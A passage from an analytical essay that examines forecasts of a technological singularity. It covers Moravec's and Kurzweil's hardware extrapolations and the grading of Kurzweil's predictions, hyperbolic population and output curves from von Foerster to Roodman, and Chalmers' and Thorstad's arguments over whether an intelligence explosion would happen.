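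Moravec then offered a simple model in which 1,000 researchers each cost $100,000 a year and each have a $100,000 computer. The computers start at 100 MIPS and double in power every year for the same money, so they reach 100 million MIPS in year 20. If the funders fire half the researchers and give their computing budget to the rest, the hardware is ready in year 19. If they keep only ten researchers, each with a $10 million machine, it is ready in year 14. Moravec did not believe AI would arrive in year 14. Discoveries depend partly on luck, he wrote, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets", so he thought ten people could not do enough trial and error.

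Hanson answered that the model was incomplete unless it included how many trials were needed and how people and computers combine to produce them. Without these, and if adding researchers never made each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

Moravec's forecast has a serious problem because he estimated only when the hardware would be ready, which was year 20. He accepted that AI also needs trial and error, but he simply assumed that 1,000 researchers would have finished that work by then.

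### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, started with a higher estimate of the brain's computing speed. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He also assumed that the calculations used in neural networks would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones, which he reckoned would bring the date forward by about six years.

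Kurzweil argued in his law of accelerating returns that an evolutionary process uses the products of each stage to create the next, so it keeps speeding up. He applied the law to living things as well as to technology, and illustrated it with a chart of historical milestones. Each technology eventually reaches its limits, but by then engineers have a reason to develop a replacement. On this view, Moore's law was only the fifth method of improving computers, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

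His evidence was a graph of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The speed that $1,000 could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Like Moravec, he concluded that the growth rate was increasing.

*The Singularity Is Near*, his 2005 book, sets out the mathematics in an appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Let *V* be the computing power that a dollar buys and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*. Together these give ordinary exponential growth. He then added the amount spent on computing, *N*, which also grows exponentially:

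d*W*/d*t* = *c* × *N* × *V*

The percentage growth rate of knowledge is now proportional to *N*, so it rises exponentially too. Kurzweil called the result double exponential growth. (The 2001 essay has an algebraic slip at this point. Its final formula has the square of time in the exponent, which is faster than exponential growth but slower than double exponential. The appendix has the right solution.)

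In these equations, knowledge grows in proportion to computing power and spending, regardless of whether people or machines do the thinking. The model therefore cannot show what would change if machines took over the design work.

To get dates, Kurzweil fitted a curve to the twentieth-century data. If *S* is the number of calculations a second that $1,000 buys, then

log₁₀ *S* = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

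The curve implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, 14 months in 2000, 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2045. He therefore expected $1,000 to buy the equivalent of one human brain around 2023 and ten billion around 2049. He kept both dates in 2005, although by then he had halved his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10^16, the same as Sandberg's. At these growth rates, halving the estimate changes the dates by less than a year. He argued that, for the same reason, even errors of several orders of magnitude would move his dates by relatively few years. But an error of a factor of 1,000 moves them by ten years if computing power doubles every year, and by twenty if it doubles every two years.

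### Why 2045?

A double exponential curve is finite at every date, so it has no mathematical singularity. Kurzweil considered hyperbolic equations, which do have one, but he found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge coming from finite matter and energy. In the first chapter of his 2005 book, he wrote that growth would only "appear essentially vertical" to unenhanced humans. He therefore had to choose a point on the curve and explain why it mattered.

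All three forecasters expected a delay between the hardware being ready and a singularity. Vinge thought writing the software would involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would probably need hardware substantially more powerful than a brain. Moravec compared computing power to a flood rising over a landscape of human skills. The flood had covered the lowlands of arithmetic and was reaching the foothills of chess and theorem proving. He expected it to cover the peaks, such as social interaction and hand-eye coordination, "within another half century". That puts full human ability near 2048, two decades after hardware parity.

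Kurzweil allowed less time for human-level AI but then added a further stage. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations a second by 2020, three years earlier than the date in his own appendix. He thought the software would come from studying the brain. Scanners were roughly doubling in resolution each year, researchers had already modelled a couple of dozen brain regions, and he expected good models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. Computers would then pass the Turing test by 2029, conversing so well that judges could not tell them from people.

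*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the remaining steps from the book. Kurzweil estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations a second. He expected the world to spend $1 trillion a year on computing by 2030, and calculated that the machines built each year would match the computing power of all human brains in the early 2030s. He did not count this as the singularity, because he thought it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations a second. A trillion dollars would then buy a billion times the computing power of all human brains, and he called this the singularity.

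Kurzweil gave no particular reason for choosing a billion, and the choice largely determines the date. His own formula, with spending at $1 trillion a year, gives these results:

| New computing power each year, compared with all human brains | Year |
|---|---|
| Equal | 2026 |
| 1,000 times | 2034 |
| 1 million times | 2042 |
| 1 billion times | 2049 |

The formula reaches his chosen threshold in 2049, four years after the date he announced. For 2045 it gives a multiple of only about 24 million. The discrepancy is small, but it shows that 2045 was a rounded judgement and did not come directly from the curve.

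AI Impacts could not see why the events of the mid-2040s would transform society when those of the early 2030s would not. It thought a billion might make sense as an upper limit, a point by which something disruptive should already have happened. It also found that Kurzweil had argued that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially, but had not shown that it would be sufficient by the time the hardware was ready. Hanson had found the same gap in Moravec's model.

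In *The Singularity is Nearer*, the sequel to his 2005 book, Kurzweil again put the singularity at around 2045.

### What computing actually cost

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 a computer costing $4,000 in 1999 money, or about $6,000 in 2019, would perform 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a blog post, compared this with an Apple iMac Pro that cost more than $10,000 and could do 11 trillion floating-point operations a second. The predicted speed was about 1,800 times the iMac's, a factor the post rounds to 1,000.

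One expensive workstation is weak evidence about the whole market, and a cheaper machine with a good graphics card would have given more computing power per dollar. A floating-point operation is also not quite the same as one of Moravec's instructions. But even a machine ten times as powerful would have been about 180 times too slow for Kurzweil's prediction, so the prediction fails whichever computer the post chose.

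The iMac provides about 1.1 trillion operations a second per $1,000, compared with Moravec's trend value of a billion in 2000. That is about ten doublings in 19 years, or one every 23 months. If another machine offered ten times as much for the money, the doubling time would be 17 months. Both rates are much slower than the yearly doubling of the late 1990s, and neither supports the expectation that doubling times would keep shrinking. At these rates, $1,000 would buy Moravec's 100 million MIPS between about 2023 and 2031, and Kurzweil's 10^16 calculations a second between about 2033 and 2044. Moravec's "before 2030" is still plausible, mainly because his estimate of the brain's computing power was so much lower than Kurzweil's.

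Moravec's forecast for supercomputers came true early. By 2005, according to Kurzweil, the fastest supercomputers could do 10^14 calculations a second, which is Moravec's estimate for the brain. Human-level AI did not follow. Moravec could reply that, as he had predicted, nobody had devoted such a machine to AI. But Hanson would also have expected this result if researchers still lacked the knowledge to use such a machine for AI.

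Moravec was wrong about how long the reluctance to spend would last. AI companies now train their systems on computers that cost far more than $20 million, so the price of a home computer is no longer a good guide to when AI can reach a given level. But he foresaw how companies would use these large computers. He expected computers at a factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, to learn from huge sets of examples under human supervision. The factory would then copy the results into many cheaper machines.

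### Grading Kurzweil's predictions

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains many other predictions for 2009 and 2019, and people have graded them several times. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 for 2009. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong, and claimed a success rate of 86 per cent by counting the first two groups as successes.

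Kurzweil marked his own predictions generously. Those he called "essentially correct" included some that he thought would come true within a few years, arguing that his predictions were for whole decades rather than particular years. He counted his prediction that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery as true, partly because people wore iPod nanos on their blouses and sleeves. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* called scoring him "a difficult and contentious exercise" and reported an earlier self-assessment in which he had found only 108 predictions in the same book, 89 entirely correct.

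The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong organised an independent assessment of the predictions for 2009. *Assessing Kurzweil* describes how he divided them into 172 statements, which nine volunteers graded in random order. One reader commented there that slightly less than a third were true, a third unclear and a third false. In a remark quoted in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, Armstrong later called them "roughly evenly divided between right and wrong", which he thought was pretty good for predictions made ten years ahead.

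He repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. Slashdot reported that they judged more than half to be plainly false.

| Assessment | Statements | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil on 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers on 2009 | 172 | About a third | About a third | About a third |
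| Armstrong's volunteers on 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

These percentages measure foresight only roughly. One of the 2009 volunteers had to mark "intelligent roads are in use" for long-distance travel as false, and the next statement, that local roads are still mostly conventional, as true. Many predictions also turn out true or false together. Kurzweil expected convincing virtual reality by 2019, including artificial touch and phone calls with life-like three-dimensional images, and this one mistake about the technology made several of his statements false.

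One reader who reviewed Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 thought he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. For example, carbon nanotubes had not replaced silicon, but speech recognition and machine translation had become good enough for everyday use, in some cases only just by 2019. This is a problem for the law of accelerating returns, because Kurzweil had claimed that he could predict hardware most reliably, and he had expected software to depend on it.

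His two main forecasts, the Turing test by the end of 2029 and the singularity by 2045, are still open. The 2019 results are a reason to distrust the hardware curve behind both, but they do not show that either date is wrong, since software may need less hardware than he thought.

### Vinge's two deadlines

Vinge did the least arithmetic and cited Moravec for the hardware trend behind his forecast. Most participants in the 1992 workshop expected hardware parity in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's range for superhuman intelligence was almost the same, 2005 to 2030, which left little time for the difficult software work he expected to come after parity.

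Vinge gave exact years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising results within thirty years. But Vinge also used the phrase "within thirty years", so his forecast has two deadlines.

The first deadline passed in March 2023. Vinge had written that greater-than-human intelligence would be created "during the next thirty years", and nothing that existed by then fitted his description. The abstract of his essay makes a weaker claim, that people would have "the technological means" to create it. This claim is harder to judge, because someone who builds a superhuman machine in 2028 could argue that the necessary hardware already existed in 2023.

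The second deadline, 2030, is four years away. Vinge was right that the singularity would not come before the earlier limit of his range, though few people would have disagreed. He said only that he would be surprised if it came after 2030, so a singularity in 2035 would count against his judgement but not strictly contradict what he wrote.

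## Do long-run growth curves point to the middle of the century?

Some forecasters have arrived at dates close to Kurzweil's 2045 without estimating the power of a brain or a computer. They fit a curve to many centuries of figures for world population or economic output, then work out when the curve reaches infinity. The best-known early date from this method is Friday 13 November 2026.

### The doomsday formula

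Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They found that one short formula matched the estimates with a typical error of about 7 per cent:

*N* = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Here *N* is the number of people alive in year *t*. The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula roughly divides 179 billion by the number of years left until late 2026. It gives about 1.9 billion people with 100 years left, 3.7 billion with 50 and 179 billion with one, and is undefined when no time is left because it divides by zero.

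This is hyperbolic growth, like the growth of a savings account whose interest rate rises with the balance. Each doubling takes about half of the remaining time.

The margin of error on the date was five and a half years either way, too wide to single out a particular day. But 0.87 of the way through 2026 is Friday, 13 November. That is also von Foerster's birthday, according to an alumni association profile (UIAA's *Ingenious*, 2020), which calls the formula "tongue-in-cheek".

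The reasoning behind the formula was more serious. Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets crowded, because its members compete for food. Fruit flies in a milk bottle behave like this. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate. A larger human population can form a more effective "coalition" against nature, and may therefore grow faster.

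They also ran the formula backwards for fun, and the result shows that a curve that fits two thousand years of data can fail outside that period. It gave a population of 200,000 a million years ago, but it put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, roughly eight times the age of the universe by the estimate they cited.

Even within those two thousand years, how well the formula fits depends on which population estimates are used. For the year 1, it gives about 95 million people, while the economist Brad DeLong's survey of long-run estimates, DeLong (1998), gives 170 million. The two are far closer for 1750, at about 680 million and 720 million. The 7 per cent error measures only how well the formula matched the estimates that the three engineers had found, and estimates for the ancient world differ by much more than that.

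### Why population left the curve

*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) lists the years in which the population reached each billion. These dates are enough to calculate how fast the population grew and how fast it would have had to grow to follow the formula.

| Period | World population | Actual growth a year | Growth in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
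| 1804–1927 | 1 to 2 billion | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1927–1960 | 2 to 3 billion | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1960–1974 | 3 to 4 billion | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1974–1987 | 4 to 5 billion | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1987–1999 | 5 to 6 billion | 1.5% | 3.0% |

For more than a decade after 1960, population grew even faster than the formula predicted, and the resulting lead took time to disappear after growth slowed. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms noted that population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, while IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) dates the departure from the curve to around 1993. The formula gives 205 billion people for the start of 2026, when the actual population was a little over 8 billion.

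News outlets revived the forecast as the date approached. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), from Hungary, explained that population had soared because medicine, hygiene and better food kept more children alive, not because parents had more babies. Once most children survived, parents chose to have fewer, especially as people moved to cities and contraception spread. The formula did not account for that choice, because it assumed that whatever had made larger populations grow faster in the past would continue to do so.

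Von Foerster and colleagues had hoped that people would take control of population growth. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for holding the population steady, and calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. According to IBTimes UK, the birth rate is now slightly less than half that level, though no such mechanism exists. The population is still growing, partly because people live longer. Origo reports that the United Nations expects it to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

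*Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026), from Argentina's Canal 26, sensibly described the date as the point at which the model's equation stops giving physically reasonable answers. But the equation stopped describing population growth in the 1970s, when growth fell below the required rate, about fifty years before the curve went to infinity. If later curves fail equally early, those that reach infinity around 2050 may already be out of date.

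### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer gave an economic explanation of why a larger population should grow faster. He made two main assumptions. The first is that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A better plough helps a thousand villages as easily as one. So if everyone has the same small chance of inventing something useful, a population ten times as large will improve its technology ten times as fast. The second assumption, which goes back to Thomas Malthus, is that technology limits population. When farming improves, people have more surviving children until each person is again living at subsistence level.

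Johansen and Sornette set out the steps. Let *L* be population and *A* technology. Technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people:

d*A*/d*t* = *B* × *L* × *A*

Output is proportional to (*AL*)^(1−α), where α lies between 0 and 1. Doubling the population therefore less than doubles output, as happens when more farmers share the same land. Since output per person has to stay at subsistence level, population can rise only when technology does. If α is one third, for example, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 2 per cent more people. Putting these together gives:

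d*L*/d*t* = ((1 − α)/α) × *B* × *L*²

The percentage growth rate of population is then proportional to population itself. This is von Foerster's curve, with an exponent of 1 instead of 0.99.

Kremer tested the prediction against population estimates going back to one million BC. According to DeLong, Kremer found that growth was roughly proportional to population until 1950. He also compared regions that had no contact with one another for thousands of years. Technology advanced faster in the regions that started with more people, with Eurasia and Africa ahead of the Americas, and Australia ahead of Tasmania. This comparison is better evidence than a fitted curve because it tests the proposed cause. But it covers only a few regions, which also differed in climate, crops and animals.

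The second assumption failed after the 1960s, when people stopped turning extra output into extra people. The first may have held, since people could still share ideas as easily as before.

### A critical date near 2052

Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, at the University of California, Los Angeles, applied the method to stock markets as well as population. A simple curve of von Foerster's type, fitted to population from year 0 to 1998, went to infinity in 2078. The same type of curve went to infinity in 2068 when fitted to the Dow Jones index of American shares since 1790, and in 2067 when fitted to the Standard & Poor's index since 1871. They considered these dates unreliable because the data were noisy.

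They therefore added waves to the curve, which get shorter as the critical date approaches. This moved the best-fit date for population to 2056, and a more elaborate version gave 2053 for the Dow. They repeated the population fit on eight slightly different data sets, and seven supported a critical date of 2052, give or take ten years.

The close agreement between the population and share-price dates is weaker evidence than it looks. The waves add three adjustable numbers to the curve, and the population series has few points. A second fit to the population data gave 2079. For the Dow, Johansen and Sornette discarded most of the fits, leaving five, because the fitted values fell outside limits taken partly from earlier work on stock-market crashes.

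Extending the Dow curve also gave values of 36,000 to 40,000 for 2018 to 2020 and 100,000 for 2026. But the index ended 2020 near 30,600 and was still below 50,000 at the end of 2025. Johansen and Sornette had advised taking the later part of the curve with a "hand-full of salt".

They did not expect anything to become infinite. In physics, a formula that goes to infinity often marks a change of state, and friction or the limited size of the system smooths out the change. They therefore took the slowdown in population growth since 1970 as a sign that the transition had begun. Their claim is hard to test because both faster and slower growth can be taken as support for it. They suggested that the transition might be a severe recession, a shift to a society that values knowledge over goods, or the settlement of other planets, but did not mention machines that design machines.

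### Choosing the milestones

Kurzweil's chart of milestones is another kind of long-run curve, in which the gaps between great events shrink towards the present. Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, objected that such charts depend on which milestones their makers choose.

A similar list shows how this can happen. In a note added to their paper, Johansen and Sornette describe work by Nottale, Chaline and Grou, who studied 14 economic crises in Western civilisation from 6500 BC to AD 1975. They found that the time left before a critical date shrank by a roughly constant factor from one crisis to the next, and put that date at 2080, give or take 30 years. Four of the crises are British and fall between 1775 and 1935, while two are Egyptian and lie 2,100 years apart. A historian who knew ancient Egypt's economy as well as Britain's might find several more crises in those 2,100 years,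 which would make the acceleration look weaker.

By the usual statistical tests, the odds of the pattern arising by chance were less than one in 10,000. But these tests do not check how the list was compiled, so they cannot show whether the person who made it treated ancient and modern history alike.

Memory alone can produce the same effect. If someone lists one important event from ten years ago, one from a hundred, one from a thousand and one from ten thousand, the gaps between them shrink towards the present. Someone who made such a list in 1900 would have found the gaps shrinking towards 1900.

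Data on population and output are better evidence than lists of milestones in one respect, because they don't depend on someone's choice of which events were historic. The disagreement about these data is over the shape of the growth curve.

### A smooth curve or a series of steps?

Hanson (2000) interpreted DeLong's estimates of world output since one million BC as a sequence of growth modes instead of one accelerating curve. The modes were hunting, then farming, then industry, and growth was exponential within each. According to Johansen and Sornette, he found that each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before.

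Hanson then asked how fast the economy would double if a fourth mode appeared. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so if the next mode were a hundred times faster, output would double about every ten weeks. This is only an illustration, because the history contains just two changes of mode, which is very little evidence for predicting a third.

If growth follows a hyperbolic curve, it should speed up noticeably as the transition approaches. On Hanson's reading, growth can stay steady for a long time and then change within a few doubling times at the old rate, so steady growth today would be no evidence either way about whether a transition is near. The data do not easily settle which reading is right. When Hanson plotted the same figures against the time left until 2050, they also lay close to the straight line that hyperbolic growth would produce, with ripples at the transitions.

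In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, found a way to test the smooth curve against its own predictions. He built a model in which growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger, but random events such as plagues and wars push it up or down. He fitted it to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and used it to simulate thousands of possible histories. In one, the economy exploded by 3000 BC, while in others it still had not by AD 5000.

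With the real economy of 2019 as the starting point, the middle estimate for the year output reaches infinity was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. That range allows for chance and for errors in fitting the model, but not for the possibility that the model has the wrong form.

Roodman fitted his model to the data up to 1700 and used it to predict output in 1820, then did the same for later dates. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 per cent of the simulated histories. This suggests that the industrial revolution was a larger break than his smooth curve could explain, which fits Hanson's reading better. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicted. In his simplest curve, which leaves out randomness, output passes $500 trillion by 2037. To reach that level from $73.6 trillion in 2019, the economy would have to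 grow by about 11 per cent a year, but it grew by less than 4 per cent a year between 2000 and 2019.

Dates such as 2047, 2050 and 2052 do not independently confirm one another, because they come largely from fitting curves to the same guesses about ancient times and the same industrial revolution. Kremer took many of his population figures from the historians McEvedy and Jones. DeLong used Kremer's figures to estimate output, inferring it from population growth where output figures were missing, and both Hanson and the pair from Los Angeles used DeLong's series. Roodman also begins with 4 million people in 10,000 BC, each producing $400 a year, and he acknowledges that the history of output before 1800 is mostly the history of population.

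### What infinity means

Roodman asked why models that fit the past well predict an impossible future. He did not present infinite output in 2047 as a forecast. His answer starts from Robert Solow's standard model of growth, which assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. Growth settles down under that assumption, but not if the economy can also invest in technology.

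His example starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, producing one unit of output a year. In the first generation, investment raises every input from 1 to 2. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. Investment is now four times as large, so each input gains 4 units and reaches 6. Output rises to 36, then to 1,764 in the next generation. If technology had stayed at 1, output would have gone from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

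Real innovations take time to spread, so output cannot become infinite in a finite time, though it could still become very large. But when Roodman added natural resources that the economy uses up, output in his simulation exploded and then collapsed. He concluded that the predicted infinity is a sign of instability, and that output might "spike or plunge". If the old pattern continues, he thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another economic explosion.

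This claim is much weaker than a prediction of a date. An unstable system may change suddenly, but we can't predict from the instability alone which way it will change or when.

### Does the economy show the signs?

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel prize-winning economist William Nordhaus looked for evidence of a singularity in recent economic statistics. In his model, economic growth can accelerate without innovation speeding up. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical run, in which labour stays constant and technology makes capital 10 per cent more productive every year. Firms can replace workers with machines easily enough that capital's share of income keeps rising, and as it rises, the economy grows ever faster.

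A forum discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, summarises six things that should already be happening if the world were approaching such a point.

| Expected sign | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity grows faster | Its growth is slowing |
| Wages grow faster | Their growth is slowing |
| Capital becomes very cheap | Outside computing, its price is falling slowly |
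| Capital grows relative to output | It is slowly shrinking relative to output |
| Capital receives nearly all income | Its share is rising, but would need about 100 years |
| Information makes up most of the capital stock | Its share is rising, but would need more than 100 years |

The last two signs are moving in the right direction, but neither suggests a singularity by 2050. The productivity slowdown fits a smooth hyperbolic curve especially poorly, because growth on such a curve should be speeding up by now.

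The tests are less decisive against Good's intelligence explosion. In Nordhaus's model, machines replace workers in producing goods while innovation continues at the same pace, but Good expected machines to take over innovation. That shift might begin in a few laboratories and show up in national statistics only later. The paper also first circulated in 2015, so most of its evidence predates the recent growth in AI spending.

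One participant in the forum discussion thought that long periods of slow growth tend to persist, which Roodman's model ignores, and that allowing for this would delay his date by at least 20 to 40 years. A more basic objection in the same discussion was that if population growth caused the past acceleration, and population is levelling off, there is little reason to expect the acceleration to resume on its own.

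### Machines in place of children

Scott Alexander (2019) argued in his blog post *1960* that slowing population growth cancelled the singularity. For most of history, people had ideas, ideas increased output, and more output supported more people, who had more ideas. This cycle stopped when societies grew richer without having more children. Alexander thought AI might restart it by letting money buy machines that do research.

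Machines that could do research could be added much faster than human researchers. A larger research budget does not lead parents to have more children, and a child born today will take about 25 years to become a researcher. A company that owned a program able to do a researcher's whole job could spend its income on more computers and run more copies within months. The copies would produce new ideas, some of which would earn money for still more computers. In Johansen and Sornette's equations, capital and technology can together produce a finite-time singularity even with a constant population, provided that each contributes strongly enough to research.

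Laboratories have bought better instruments and computers for decades, but economic growth has not accelerated, so buying more equipment is not enough by itself. As long as machines only assist with design, the number of capable people limits how much research the money can buy. Machine-led design would remove that limit.

The explosion dates of 2047 and 2052 come from extending a process that weakened in the 1970s, so they would not apply even if machines restored the old feedback. A new process would start when machines could do the research, and its speed would depend on how quickly they could improve technology and how much it cost to build more of them.

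## Why would machines designing machines be a break with earlier change?

People have always used tools to make better tools, so anyone who expects a discontinuity when machines take over design has to explain what would be different. A discontinuity is a lasting jump in the rate of technological change that the earlier trend would not have predicted. Proponents argue that machine designers could design better designers as well as better products, think faster than people, multiply faster than people, and produce designs that no human could have foreseen. Critics have disputed all four arguments, some of which are much weaker without the others.

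### Improving the designer

A better loom weaves more cloth, but it does not design looms. Its inventor is no cleverer for having built it, so the next improvement has to come from the same kind of mind as the last. Good thought that a machine able to design machines would remove this limit. Chalmers set out the argument as three premises:

1. There will be AI, which he defined as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
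2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Every premise has an exception for what he called defeaters, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop.

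His main argument for the first premise is that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. For the second, he argues that people will probably create AI by an "extendible" method, meaning one they can easily improve. Engineers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm soon after they get it to work. But parents, who already produce human-level intelligence by having children, can't produce geniuses by getting better at it, and making a brain simulation more accurate only brings it closer to the brain it simulates.

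The third premise depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considered this the argument's most crucial assumption. If each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the latest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. If the gains instead halve with each generation, from 10 per cent to 5, then to 2.5, and so on, the total gain never reaches 22 per cent, however long the chain. In both cases every machine designs something more intelligent than itself, so we cannot tell from Good's reasoning alone which to expect.

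It is also unclear what "10 per cent more intelligent" means. Chalmers admitted that if the thesis holds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore offered a version that replaces intelligence with some ability, perhaps programming, that helps a system create successors with more of the same ability. Other abilities would grow to the extent that they are correlated with that one. This version is easier to defend, but it allows for machines that become extraordinary programmers without getting much better at science or making peace.

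In a reply to his critics, Chalmers repeated a parody of the argument for an intelligence explosion, suggested by a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher would be someone who teaches better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably be a 'teaching explosion'". Nobody expects this to happen, and Chalmers suggested that the limited capacity of pupils' brains might make each improvement smaller than the last, and that designing AI might be different. He may be right, but since the two arguments have the same form, the difference would have to come from facts about teaching and programming.

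His evidence for proportionality was brief. He thought that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, found two faults in this argument. First, it relies on a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that gains would stay proportionate over a long chain of machines. Second, it confuses intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, and Turing's computers could not design anything.

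Both criticisms seem right. They leave the proportionality thesis with little support, though they do not show that it is false. Chalmers said in his reply that his argument's success might depend largely on this thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article had focused on it.

### Do improvements get harder to find?

Thorstad also gave reasons to expect the gains to shrink. He compared research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first and those that remain are deeper and more wary. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet crop yields grew more slowly.

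Easy discoveries have also become scarcer in computing, where the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argued that machine researchers would face the same scarcity, because it is a feature of the problem and not of whoever is working on it. He conceded that machines might do better in one respect, because human scientists have to learn more and more before they can contribute, and machines are better at storing large amounts of knowledge.

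The semiconductor figures can also support the other side. Chips kept improving at about the same rate in those years because the industry increased its research effort to make up for falling research productivity. If machines could supply research effort much faster than money and universities can, progress might speed up even as discoveries became harder to make. The outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of making discoveries.

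Thorstad next objected that large increases in computing power have brought only modest increases in performance. He cited a survey in which Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in computing power had led to only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and he doubted that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent as a result.

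Part of this objection depends on the choice of scale. In the Elo system used for chess ratings, every 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten. If a player's rating rises in a straight line, the odds therefore rise exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence, a difficulty Chalmers had noticed in his own argument.

Physical limits are another reason for doubt, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers accepted that there are limits, but thought it would be surprising if evolution had happened to bring human intelligence close to them. A process that has a limit can also start very fast.

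Thorstad argued against a sustained explosion that leaves machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He allowed that falling research productivity might not be a severe obstacle to going "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. A break with earlier change could be much smaller than the explosion he rejected, so his case against that explosion is stronger than his case against any break at all.

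### Thinking faster

The proportionality thesis does not determine how long each generation takes. To argue that AI++ would follow quickly, Chalmers assumed that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the brain. Vinge had already centred his argument on speed, using a comparison with evolution.

Natural selection tests a new kind of animal by letting it live or die, and each test takes a lifetime. In Vinge's words, "the world acts as its own simulator". A person can imagine climbing out on a thin branch and decide against it without dying. Vinge thought that this ability let people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. He argued that machines running the same kind of trial at much higher speeds would differ from us as much as we differ from other animals.

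Hal Finney added that a computer's simulations can be larger and more detailed than anything a person can imagine. But a simulation can't be more accurate than the knowledge that goes into it. Someone who has never seen a branch break cannot work out from imagination alone how much weight a branch will bear. Researchers have to get such facts from experiments, and many experiments cannot be sped up.

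Thorstad made this point with an argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. A project that needs nine days of thought and one day in the laboratory will still take a day, even if the thinking takes no time.

The French AI researcher François Chollet thinks that this is what usually happens. In AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing", but says that an improvement to one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. Chollet had already made a wider case against the intelligence explosion in an essay of 2017. The fullest answer, which quotes much of the essay, is MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence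 Research Institute, the later name of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute.)

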